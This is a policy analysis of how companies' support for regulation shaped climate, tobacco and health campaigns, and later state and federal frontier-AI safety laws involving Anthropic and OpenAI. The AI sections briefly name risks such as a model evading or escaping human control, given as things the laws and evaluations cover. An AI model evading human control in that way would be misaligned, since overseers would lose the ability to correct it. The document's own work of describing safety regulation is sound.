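The same day, Caterpillar, a construction equipment maker and USCAP member, withdrew its support for the bill. ConocoPhillips also came out against it, complaining that oil refineries would get too few permits. Both companies left USCAP in February 2010, along with BP. As with Citigroup and the 2009 mortgage bill, advocates had conceded too much too early, and the climate bill's concessions to business stayed in the text after some of the businesses had left.

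The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. Republicans boycotted the committee that approved the first version. Senators John Kerry, Joseph Lieberman and Lindsey Graham then tried to attract Republicans with support for nuclear power and offshore drilling, but Graham, the only Republican among them, withdrew in April 2010. The bill never gained another Republican supporter, and Democratic leaders abandoned it on July 22.

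By then environmental groups were openly divided. Greenpeace had called the first House draft a good first step, but both it and Friends of the Earth opposed the version that emerged from Waxman's committee. Several smaller groups preferred a rival Senate bill by Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, that would have capped emissions and returned most of the permit revenue to the public. When 1Sky, an alliance that eventually had 643 partner organizations, was considering this approach in 2008, Krupp told its board president, Betsy Taylor, that it "would be a disaster". 1Sky later opposed the Kerry-Lieberman bill because it would have ended the EPA's authority to regulate greenhouse gases.

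The coalition had fragmented, although many of these groups had never been close to the national organizations in USCAP. The companies' demands clearly contributed to the split. Since 2007, the companies had wanted a law that overrode the EPA, which 1Sky refused to accept.

### Was the bargain with companies a mistake?

The Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol, the best-known critic of USCAP's strategy, argues in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that the partnership constrained environmental groups more than companies. A company could negotiate a favorable bill and still benefit if its trade association defeated the bill. EDF and NRDC could not campaign for a stricter bill without breaking the agreement, and EDF's president, Fred Krupp, had built his career on such agreements. Skocpol writes that in this kind of negotiation "the needy, inflexible side will surely give more".

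She also argues that the groups assumed large companies could deliver Republican votes. By 2009 Republican legislators had more to fear from the Tea Party, a conservative movement with about 900 local groups and wealthy backers who could finance challengers in primary elections. USCAP's supporters spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising but built no comparable organizations to press legislators in their own districts, and the public barely understood the policy. In a May 2009 poll, only 24 percent of Americans could say that cap and trade had to do with the environment.

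Eric Pooley, a journalist who wrote a history of the campaign and then joined EDF, replied in Grist's *Why the climate bill failed* that USCAP had broken big business's "de facto veto" over climate legislation and was the main reason the bill passed the House. Campaigners had also sought allies among unions, churches and veterans, but none of those alliances became as strong as the one with business. Pooley thought the strategy was sound but that the campaigners carried it out badly. He also blamed Obama for putting health care first.

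The House vote gives Pooley's argument some support. If USCAP's companies persuaded even four members to vote yes instead of no, they decided the outcome, though there is no direct evidence that they did. But Pooley also conceded that many groups with strong local networks did not join the campaign because the bill did not excite them. This supports Skocpol's case more than his own, because the concessions that kept companies in the partnership also put off people who might have campaigned for the bill.

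David Roberts, a Grist journalist, agreed with Skocpol that the Republican Party's move to the right had doomed the strategy. But he argued in *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap and trade fight* that without the recession or the 60-vote requirement, the bill would have passed and everyone would be praising USCAP's cleverness. In *Learning from the cap and trade debate*, Skocpol denied that the bill had come close to passing in 2010. In April 2009, more than two dozen Democratic senators had voted to rule out passing climate legislation by a simple majority. Many Democrats from coal and manufacturing states were glad to have the 60-vote requirement, so it was more than bad luck.

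Skocpol is convincing about why companies could not win over the Senate, but less convincing about whether a popular campaign could have. Her main comparison is with health reform, which Congress passed in March 2010 after a large grassroots effort. But health reformers had important advantages, since Democrats were more united on health care than on coal and could pass the final compromises by majority vote. Congressional staff told Bartosiewicz and Miley that they doubted any amount of public support would have saved the climate bill.

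Almost everyone in this argument had an interest in it. The Rockefeller Family Fund, which supported Cantwell's approach, commissioned the studies by Skocpol and by Bartosiewicz and Miley, although it gave the latter two, who were journalists, full editorial freedom. Pooley worked for the organization that had led the USCAP strategy. At a 2013 symposium on the subject, the director of the Sierra Club's campaign against coal blamed the coal lobby, according to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013).

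### Excluding: the tobacco treaty and a foundation

Tobacco control has gone furthest in refusing to deal with companies. The World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control is a 2003 treaty that had 181 parties by January 2019. Its Article 5.3 requires governments to protect health policy from the "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Guidelines that the parties adopted in 2008 start from the principle that the industry's interests cannot be reconciled with those of public health. They advise governments to meet tobacco companies only when necessary for regulation, to do so openly, and to reject partnerships and voluntary agreements.

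Article 5.3 binds governments, but many health organizations follow the same policy. The United States has never ratified the treaty, so American health groups' talks with Philip Morris over FDA regulation did not conflict with any treaty obligation.

The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World tested this policy. Derek Yach, who had once run the WHO's tobacco program, announced the foundation in September 2017. Philip Morris International had promised it roughly $80 million a year for 12 years to help end smoking. The WHO refused to work with the foundation and asked governments and health organizations to do the same. In January 2018, the deans of 17 American schools of public health said they would not take the foundation's money.

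The company had given them reason for suspicion. It had sued Uruguay over large graphic warnings on cigarette packs, a case it lost in 2016. *Identifying misleading corporate narratives* (Fitzpatrick, Bertscher and Gilmore, 2022) discusses a leaked company plan for 2014 to 2024 whose main priority was "normalization". The company wanted to achieve this by being seen as "part of the solution" to disease. A partnership with the WHO or a leading university would have helped it do that, whatever research the money paid for.

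Refusing also protected health groups from the kind of split Philip Morris had planned in Project Sunrise. If every organization follows the same rule, none has to decide whether a particular offer is good enough, none can negotiate for the rest, and a company looking for moderate partners finds very few.

Watts and Freeman (2019), in *Where There's Smoke, There's Fire*, studied 124 news articles from the first six months of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. They classified 64 as opposed to the foundation, 25 as favorable and 35 as neutral. The most common argument was that the foundation lacked credibility because Philip Morris International funded it. Despite this exclusion, reporters quoted or paraphrased tobacco companies in 54 of the articles, more than any other type of source.

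Yach argued that exclusion had drawbacks. Smoking still killed about seven million people a year, progress in carrying out the treaty had slowed, and he thought smokers who would not quit needed less harmful products. A researcher who wanted to study such products risked losing colleagues' trust by taking the foundation's money. Of the 23 health academics quoted in the articles, 18 opposed the foundation and three supported it.

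The refusals eventually had some effect. In October 2023, the foundation said it would change its name, cut all ties with Philip Morris International and never again seek tobacco industry money. The company lost the respectable connection it had paid for, but the foundation kept the money, including a further payment of more than $120 million that it had just accepted. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Philip Morris International's Massive Public Relations Campaign* says the foundation had failed to win acceptance in public health, and still calls it a public relations ploy. If the foundation now funds research the industry dislikes, the case for shunning it will be much weaker.

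The Campaign's position on the foundation is stricter than its own past conduct. It held talks with Philip Morris over FDA regulation, which a policy of exclusion would have ruled out. Without those talks, health groups would have avoided a bitter quarrel but might have had to wait longer for a law.

Excluding a company makes most sense when the advocates' full success would end its industry's main business. Cigarette companies earn their money from smoking, which health groups want people to stop. But DuPont could give up CFCs and sell something else, so advocates would have gained little by refusing to speak to it. A power company can likewise replace its coal plants.

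Philip Morris International says its interests are changing in the same way, because it now sells heated tobacco and other products that do not burn. Fitzpatrick and colleagues tested this by comparing what the company told the public with what it told investors between 2012 and 2019. The company emphasized transformation on its website and in its videos, but concentrated on cigarettes and the strength of its cigarette brands in its reports to investors. This difference is a good reason to doubt the public message, although investor reports naturally describe whatever a company mostly sells at the time. If the company earned nearly all its money from much safer products, its conflict with health groups would be smaller, though those products would still be addictive.

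### Pressuring: accepting help without a truce

An advocacy group can also welcome a company's support for one rule and immediately campaign for the next. Environmental groups, for example, praised DuPont for giving up CFCs and then fought it over limits on HCFCs.

Health Care for America Now (HCAN), the grassroots campaign that Skocpol contrasts with USCAP, shows how to organize such pressure, though the example is imperfect because its main target, the health insurance industry, never really became an ally. HCAN brought together unions, consumer groups and community organizations in 2008, before Obama's election. Its members first agreed on a published set of principles, which more than 70 members of Congress, including Obama, had endorsed by October. While other reformers bargained with health companies, HCAN described private insurers as enemies of reform and demanded a "public option",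 a government insurance plan that would compete with them.

In early 2010, when the whole reform was in danger, HCAN stopped insisting on the public option but kept pressing Democrats to pass the rest. The law they passed extended coverage to millions of people and required most Americans to have insurance, which brought insurers new customers without a public competitor. Senate insiders whom Skocpol interviewed dismissed HCAN's influence, but she thinks they probably owed their victory partly to its work in legislators' districts.

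A group that wants to apply this approach to a company should publish its minimum demand before negotiations start, so that its members can see whether their leaders have conceded too much and the company knows what it must do to win the group's support. The group also has to distinguish what it hopes for from what it will insist on. HCAN was willing to accept a law without the public option, while 1Sky did oppose a climate bill that ended the EPA's authority. A group that abandons its stated minimum will struggle to convince anyone that its next one is firm.

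The group also needs to know what the company is doing in private. It can ask the company to publish the amendments it requests, list the trade associations it pays, and say publicly when it disagrees with them. USCAP's members had a common blueprint, but Parr said that by the spring of 2010 they were lobbying Congress "completely separately". If a company refuses to disclose this much, advocates should be slower to vouch for it.

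Finally, the group should not share a budget with the company. USCAP's environmental members paid their own dues, so the companies had not bought their support, but the joint project was expensive to abandon. HCAN raised $47 million, mostly from foundations and its own members. Foundation money can also restrict a group. A few closely connected foundations paid for much of the climate campaign, and Taylor worried that they encouraged everyone to follow the same strategy.

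### Which groups can afford to apply pressure?

Pressure works only if the company has something to fear. Kierán Suckling, who ran the Center for Biological Diversity, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that advocates should negotiate after they have beaten industry and are "holding really strong hammers". He thought USCAP's environmental members had negotiated with companies that did not feel threatened. He was only partly right, because the companies were worried about EPA regulation. But the environmental groups had not created that threat, and they supported bills that would have reduced it.

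A group with many active members, good lawyers or money to spend on elections can create threats of its own. HCAN expected each organization on its steering committee to contribute two staff members and at least $500,000 in cash and other resources, though it made allowances for some smaller groups. American tax law is another obstacle, because most of the groups that led the climate campaign were charities, which can do only limited lobbying and cannot support or oppose candidates. In the two years before Obama took office, oil, gas and electricity companies spent nearly $492 million on lobbying, while the environmental groups spent about $35 million.

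Small groups can attack a company freely because they have little access to lose, but they also have little to offer it. Large groups often have more to offer, but they risk losing access if they attack. One solution is for some groups to negotiate while others campaign for more, as happened in health reform. This fails if the negotiators try to quiet the campaigners. Taylor said the national environmental groups begged local ones to act as "good soldiers" during the Senate debate. The local groups' complaints might have helped the negotiators resist further concessions.

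Even a powerful group may pressure the wrong target. By 2010 the climate bill's fate depended on Republican senators who worried about primary voters, so winning more concessions from Duke Energy would not have changed many votes. HCAN, by contrast, spent much of its effort on Democrats in Congress, who could pass the health care law. A company can also leave a coalition if the pressure becomes too great, and three companies left USCAP under much milder conditions.

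Accepting one step and fighting for the next also works only if a next step is possible, as it was under the Montreal Protocol. The Kerry-Lieberman bill, by contrast, would have overridden state limits on carbon and ended much of the EPA's power to set limits of its own, so groups that accepted it would have had to go back to the Senate for anything stricter.

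## Did Anthropic's support help to pass stronger state AI laws?

After a modest win in one state, advocates of AI safety laws have usually been able to propose a stronger version in another. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Anthropic, the frontier developer that makes Claude, has backed several of these bills while other companies resisted them.

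Anthropic's support probably helped, but it is hard to identify a state law that would have failed without it. California's SB 53 had passed the state Senate 37 to 0 before Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also endorsed the Illinois law. A Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supports and OpenAI and Google oppose would be a better test, but legislators there were still negotiating in early December 2026.

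### What the bills require

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) explains that these developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

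The developer must also summarize its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It must regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The law protects employees who report serious dangers. But it doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be, so the state can't penalize a company for writing weak rules for itself, though it can penalize the company for breaking them.

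Illinois's SB 315 adds a yearly audit, in which an outside firm checks whether the developer follows its own policies. The Massachusetts bill would also have outsiders evaluate the models themselves. For example, a developer's framework might require extra safeguards only once a model can design a new pathogen without help. If the model can already guide a trained biologist through most of the work, the developer could pass its audit while an independent evaluator reported a serious danger. In *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026), OpenAI's head of state policy, Donnie Fowler, likened the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

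| Bill | Main provision | Companies | Advocates and experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety protocols and audits; no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | Google, Meta and OpenAI raised objections; Anthropic moved from opposition to cautious approval | Safety groups sponsored it | Governor vetoed it |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Developers publish and follow their own frameworks | Anthropic for; trade associations against or seeking changes | More than 50 organizations for | Law |
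| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Anthropic co-founder criticized the first version; Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the final one | Secure AI Project for | Law, after the governor softened it |
| SB 3444, Illinois, 2026 | Limits developers' liability for catastrophes | OpenAI for; Anthropic against | Law professors critical | Illinois enacted SB 315 instead |
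| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Adds yearly outside audits | OpenAI and Anthropic for; some trade groups against | Secure AI Project for | Law |
| Senate economic development bill, Massachusetts, 2026 | Adds independent evaluations at least every 120 days | Anthropic for; OpenAI and Google against | Encode and Secure AI Project for | Still in negotiation |

### California's first attempt

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was much stricter than SB 53. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, developers would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down, and they could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

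Much of the industry objected to the bill. According to ThePrint, Google and Meta sent Wiener their concerns, and OpenAI said AI regulation belonged with the federal government. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, told Wiener the bill would hinder innovation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it.

Anthropic did not support the original version either. In July 2024, it promised the Assembly that it would support the bill if legislators made all the changes it wanted (Anthropic, 2024). Its main complaint was that the state would set standards for safety protocols and could sue companies that fell short, even if nobody had come to harm. Anthropic argued that researchers did not yet know which precautions worked. It had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it applied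 the policy to a product launch.

Anthropic proposed letting each company write its own safety protocol and punishing companies mainly for failing to publish one or lying about it. If a catastrophe followed, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. This would have avoided writing bad technical rules into law, but it relied on companies fearing a lawsuit after a disaster. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit weakens as the possible disaster gets larger.

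AI Safety Newsletter's *California AI Legislation* reported that Wiener amended the bill in August in response to Anthropic and others. A few days later, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new text was halfway between the original and its own proposal. It thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was "not certain of this". Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, gave the bill clearer support that month.

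The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it covered only the largest models and ignored whether companies used them in risky settings. Anthropic's letter could not have helped much with this objection, because it had praised the bill for concentrating on large developers. Wiener had weakened the bill for a company that endorsed it only hesitantly, and he still did not get a law. Senators struck a better bargain with Citigroup over mortgages in 2009, since Citigroup at least endorsed their bill outright. But Anthropic had warned that it might not support a bill with only some of its changes, and Wiener was also trying to satisfy other critics.

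### How SB 53 compares with what Anthropic wanted

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for recommendations, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to follow their report. The result was close to what Anthropic had requested in 2024:

| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 after the August 2024 amendments | SB 53 after the September 2025 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| No new state regulator | Dropped the new division but gave some of its powers to an existing agency | No new regulator |
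| Few penalties before harm occurs | Narrower powers, but the attorney general could still seek court orders | Penalties for failing to publish, report or follow a framework |
| No duty on cloud companies to check their customers | Kept the duty | No such duty |
| 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Kept a shorter deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| No whistleblower rules for contractors | Kept broad protections | Protects employees only |
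| Liability after a catastrophe that depends on the quality of the protocol | Included | Not included |

Anthropic was not necessarily responsible for these similarities. Trade associations wanted many of the same things, and Politico reported that OpenAI and others had apparently influenced the September amendments. The experts' report also favored transparency, but it emphasized independent evaluation as well, and legislators removed a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

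Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $200 million training a model could have faced a penalty of up to $20 million for a first offense and $60 million for a repeat. SB 53's limit of $1 million would be 0.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company its main duties cover. The two penalties are not exactly comparable, because SB 1047's would have applied when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, while SB 53's can apply when a required document is missing.

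The last row of the table is the most awkward for Anthropic because SB 53 falls short of the standard the company had set a year earlier. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that transparency alone would let companies declare very weak safety practices and face little more than public disapproval. It wanted stronger incentives as well, such as liability. SB 53 punishes a company for ignoring its safety framework but does little about a weak framework.

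Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after legislators narrowed it. The company said the bill would formalize what it and other leading developers already did, and would keep competition from pushing them to disclose less. It also wanted later rules to require more detail about testing and to let regulators update the requirements. Because Anthropic already did what the bill would require, we can infer little about its motives from the endorsement.

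KQED called the endorsement a big win for Wiener and thought it might help persuade Newsom to sign the bill. It may have, since Anthropic could say from experience that the duties were manageable. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company already did this kind of testing while remaining profitable and growing fast. But Newsom also had good reason to sign because the bill was based on his own experts' report, and he signed it at the end of September. The endorsement came in the last week of the legislative session, so it could have played only a small part in the bill's progress up to then.

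### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. The original bill had penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident. Anthropic took no official position, but Jack Clark, one of its founders, complained on X that the bill was too broad and that large fines for technical violations could hurt smaller companies.

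New York's advocates got a strict bill through the legislature without Anthropic's endorsement. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a softer version that kept the 72-hour deadline but cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the softer version.

OpenAI and Anthropic first backed different bills in Illinois. In April 2026 OpenAI supported SB 3444, which *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) describes as a limit on liability. The bill would have shielded a developer with a public safety plan from liability if its model caused 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, unless the developer acted intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI said this approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses.

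Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". It backed SB 3261, which would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for certain harms to children. Two law professors who spoke to Munis also criticized SB 3444. Anat Lior pointed out that companies doing highly dangerous work are usually liable even if they are not at fault, and Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". Experts already doubted that SB 3444 would pass, so Anthropic's opposition may not have made much difference.

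By late May both companies had endorsed SB 315. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, even though a trade group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. Transformer took the endorsements as a sign that frontier developers did not expect the audits to burden them heavily. The law was still stronger than California's, and it included the kind of outside audit that California had dropped eight months earlier.

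### Massachusetts would go further

In Massachusetts, the companies disagree about a stricter rule. *Senate No. 3224* (2026), a July amendment from the state Senate, would require large developers to publish a report on catastrophic risks at least every 180 days, undergo a yearly audit, and have their frontier models independently evaluated at least every 120 days.

Evaluators would get access to the developer's most capable models, including unreleased ones. They would assess each type of catastrophic risk and how far the models could automate AI research. They would also say whether they disagreed with the developer's risk report and whether its redactions were justified. They would publish their findings within 30 days of giving them to the developer. The developer could pay them, but the payment could not depend on the results. The attorney general would set standards for evaluators and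 look into licensing them.

Ryan quotes Anthropic as calling the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Anthropic's support for this bill is better evidence of its intentions than its endorsement of SB 53, because the bill would let outsiders publicly contradict the company's account of its models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that the advocacy groups Encode and Secure AI Project also support the bill's language. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* first reported the split among AI companies.

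OpenAI says the evaluations would delay models that could help defend against cyberattacks. They would take up staff time, but the amendment would not make developers wait for an evaluator's report before releasing a model, and the state could not use the findings to stop development. OpenAI's stronger argument is that if every state wrote its own evaluation rules, developers might spend a lot of effort answering similar questions in different formats. OpenAI wants Massachusetts to copy Illinois instead.

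The AI provisions are part of a much larger bill. The Daily Hampshire Gazette reported in *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026) that senators also attached a controversial change to a tax rebate law. The House had already voted 148 to 2 for its own version, which has no rules on frontier AI. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that six negotiators have been trying to reconcile the two versions since July 30. One of them is Senator Barry Finegold, who sponsored the AI provisions.

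The bill was still stuck on December 3 and will expire if both chambers do not agree on it by January 5, 2027. *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reports that the House majority leader did not expect the legislature to finish all 13 bills then in negotiation. When Ryan wrote in August, Governor Maura Healey had not agreed to the provisions either. If the whole bill fails over taxes or lack of time, that will be weak evidence about Anthropic's influence.

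### Did other companies follow Anthropic?

OpenAI has moved toward regulation, but usually by accepting rules that other states have already adopted or seem likely to adopt. It objected to SB 1047, later cited its work with California and New York legislators as evidence that it supports transparency, and endorsed audits in Illinois. When Massachusetts proposed stricter rules, OpenAI treated the Illinois law as the standard for other states to match. It told Munis in April that it hoped state laws would "inform a national framework".

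OpenAI may have endorsed the Illinois bill to follow Anthropic's example, or because it decided that some law was inevitable and this one was tolerable. The second explanation seems more likely, because OpenAI did not follow Anthropic in Massachusetts, where the rule was stricter and less certain to pass. The American Petroleum Institute behaved similarly when it endorsed a federal methane rule that was already likely to return. OpenAI's endorsement in Illinois was still useful to advocates, because it meant that one of the largest companies the bill would cover was not opposing it.

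Trade associations changed their positions less. In September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations thanked Wiener for improving SB 53 but still opposed it unless he made more changes. They complained that its main duties depended on a developer's size, when a small company could also build a dangerous model. They also thought a $1 million fine was too high for a paperwork error. Other business groups opposed the bill outright.

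Anthropic has therefore split the industry without winning over most of it. Two of its largest competitors oppose it on the Massachusetts bill, much as Citigroup was alone among the big banks. But a state legislature can pass a bill by a simple majority, so advocates need fewer companies to change sides than they did in the US Senate.

### Was SB 53 a weak substitute or a first step?

SB 53 did not noticeably divide advocates. Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, and its supporters included AI safety groups, labor unions, privacy organizations, parents' groups and the University of California. But legislators made the last amendments only days before the committee listed these supporters, and committee staff noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. The list therefore shows broad support for the bill, though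 perhaps not for every concession in the final text.

The case against SB 53 is that it used up the political momentum behind SB 1047 and delivered much less. It required no audits, didn't prohibit releasing a dangerous model, and set much smaller penalties. Legislators could say they had dealt with AI safety, and companies could offer a law they already complied with as the template for everyone else. OpenAI used the Illinois law to argue against the Massachusetts one, which suggests this danger is real.

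Scott Wisor of Secure AI Project argues that state laws strengthen advocates' position in Congress. He told Transformer that advocates would not accept a weak federal deal and "have a stronger hand to play when stronger laws are on the books". Representative Jay Obernolte had been offering mandatory transparency in return for a moratorium on state AI laws. Once Illinois required audits, advocates who took that deal would have lost a requirement they had already won. Similarly, in the bargaining example, even moderate groups rejected the company's weak bill when it would replace state laws that were nearly as strict.

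Wisor's argument fits what has happened so far. Capitol Wolf reported that advocates described a bill to regulate powerful models as only the first step, and they did keep asking for more. Secure AI Project supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, then wrote to the Massachusetts negotiators in favor of independent evaluations. If the coalition had adopted Anthropic's 2024 position, it would have stopped at SB 53. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, so it was not really the alternative to SB 53 in 2025.

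But SB 1047 would have stopped a company from releasing a model that its own tests showed to be dangerous, and none of the three state laws does. Even the Massachusetts bill would only require the company to let outsiders say that the model is dangerous. The gains could also disappear if Congress overrides state laws without replacing them with something as strict. This is why the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's own draft federal bill worried some of the groups that had sided with the company in the states.

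### Election money

Both sides have also spent heavily on elections. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Its main opponent is Leading the Future, a political committee that launched in 2025 with more than $100 million and whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee is close to OpenAI but does not belong to it. OpenAI's head of global affairs told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending "in a very general way", according to Transformer.

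Anthropic's money let advocates reward politicians for supporting regulation and defend them from attack, which most of the groups in the 2009 climate campaign had no way to do. But it was only about a fifth of what Leading the Future started with. The money also made advocates more dependent on a company that may not always agree with them. A group that had planned its campaigns around such donations would find it harder to oppose a bill that the donor supported.

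Neither side's spending is easy to connect to the state laws. The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously in an election year despite Leading the Future's spending, and the committee's advocacy arm announced its support for the bill after the vote. An OpenAI researcher welcomed this as a possible sign of improvement. Election results are also a poor measure of influence, because political groups often support candidates who would probably have won anyway. Leading the Future, for example, spent almost $1 million supporting Representative Ritchie Torres and hundreds of thousands supporting Representative Rob Menendez, both incumbents.

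The public mood may have mattered more than either group's spending. PYMNTS reported that legislators increasingly saw fighting the AI industry as an advantage in elections. If so, advocates had a reason to keep some distance from every AI company, including the one funding their side.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means a company gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for most of the new state regulation, which he said was damaging start-ups.

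Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so hurting them would make no sense. He added that SB 53 exempted smaller companies. He had already told KQED in September that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it.

Sacks was wrong about who started the state bills. Advocacy groups sponsored both California bills. Anthropic opposed the first version of SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 in the last week of the session and did not endorse the RAISE Act before it passed. Sacks's concern about the burden on start-ups is also weak for SB 53, because trade associations complained that the bill demanded too much of large developers and too little of small ones.

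Raising rivals' costs is not a very convincing motive either. Google and OpenAI already published safety frameworks, so SB 53 would have cost them little more than it cost Anthropic. Google was also far larger and could more easily absorb a fixed cost like an audit. A company in Anthropic's position could gain more from rules that burdened developers without safety programs. Anthropic did complain in 2024 that some companies still had none, but advocates wanted the law to fix the same problem.

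The charge has some basis, however, because Anthropic helped define what counted as reasonable regulation. It asked for specific changes in 2024, and the law that passed in 2025 contained most of them. The exemption for smaller companies may also become less generous. Someone Capitol Wolf interviewed about a bill of this kind argued that $500 million in revenue would not be much as the AI industry grew, and that the bill's definitions could also cover companies that adapt other developers' models.

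It is hard to find evidence that Sacks's accusation stopped advocates from passing a state law. New York, Illinois and the Massachusetts Senate all acted after he made it. An attempt to block state AI laws through a defense bill also failed, according to PYMNTS. OpenAI's endorsement in Illinois made it hard to describe audits as something only Anthropic wanted. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how legislators, advocates and several parts of the industry have called for independent assessment.

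The accusation may have done more harm in Washington, where Sacks had influence. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. The administration already disliked those laws, so the order can't be attributed to Anthropic's support for them. But the accusation gave Republican legislators who wanted to vote against an AI bill a respectable reason that didn't involve defending the industry.

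Advocates who appear too close to Anthropic can make it harder to answer the charge that their bill serves the company. A photograph in *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist* (Moberg, 2026) shows Finegold discussing his plans at an Axios event in October 2026, in front of a backdrop with Anthropic's logo. Anthropic was the large developer that supported his bill, which OpenAI and Google opposed. SB 53's sponsors could answer that charge better because they could point to dozens of organizations with no stake in Anthropic's success.

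## Why did Anthropic's draft federal bill turn safety advocates against it?

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. Within days, the draft drew attacks from advocates whose groups had backed the same state laws as Anthropic. It would have overridden large parts of those laws, and its critics thought it offered less in return than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress. It also fell short of what Anthropic had publicly asked for four months earlier.

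### What Anthropic asked for in June

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding rules on frontier AI in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He had earlier favored laws that only required companies to disclose their safety practices, but he now thought the risks had arrived. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had shown how much AI could help attackers break into computer systems, and he worried that biological threats would follow.

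Amodei compared frontier models to airplanes, which must pass safety tests before carrying passengers. Independent testers would check each powerful model for the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, to escape human control, and to automate AI research. Anthropic's companion page, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains that automated research is on the list because it could make the other dangers grow faster.

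A government agency could do the testing, or private organizations could do it if the government authorized and inspected them. The government could then block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei also wanted safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions.

### The bill already before Congress

Representative Jay Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Representative Lori Trahan agreed to work with him, and wrote that Mythos's cyberattack abilities had motivated her. Their June discussion draft was 269 pages long and also covered subjects such as workforce training and international standards, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet*, an article for readers worried about AI risk, called the draft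 the best-drafted federal AI bill so far.

On July 23, the two sponsors and four colleagues from both parties introduced the parts on frontier AI as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this took only seven weeks. The act would license independent evaluators and let the government stop companies from deploying risky models. It would also override state laws on catastrophic risk, which is one reason Americans for Responsible Innovation gave it only qualified praise.

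Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says that Majority Leader John Thune and Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz were negotiating a separate Senate bill, while Senator Maria Cantwell and some safety groups wanted the government to have a larger role in reviewing models. By October, advocates had a bipartisan House bill they could try to improve, and some already thought the Senate's negotiators were offering too little.

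### How the draft compared

A spokesperson for Anthropic confirmed that the draft was real and said it represented the framework the company had been promoting since June. In several places, however, it was weaker than both that framework and the FRONTIER Act:

| Issue | Anthropic's June proposals | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate models | A government agency, or private groups that the government authorizes and inspects | Evaluators who meet standards and hold a license | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves |
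| Blocking a model | The government may block models that pose unacceptable risks | The government may stop deployment of risky models | Commerce must convince a federal judge that a large disaster is imminent |
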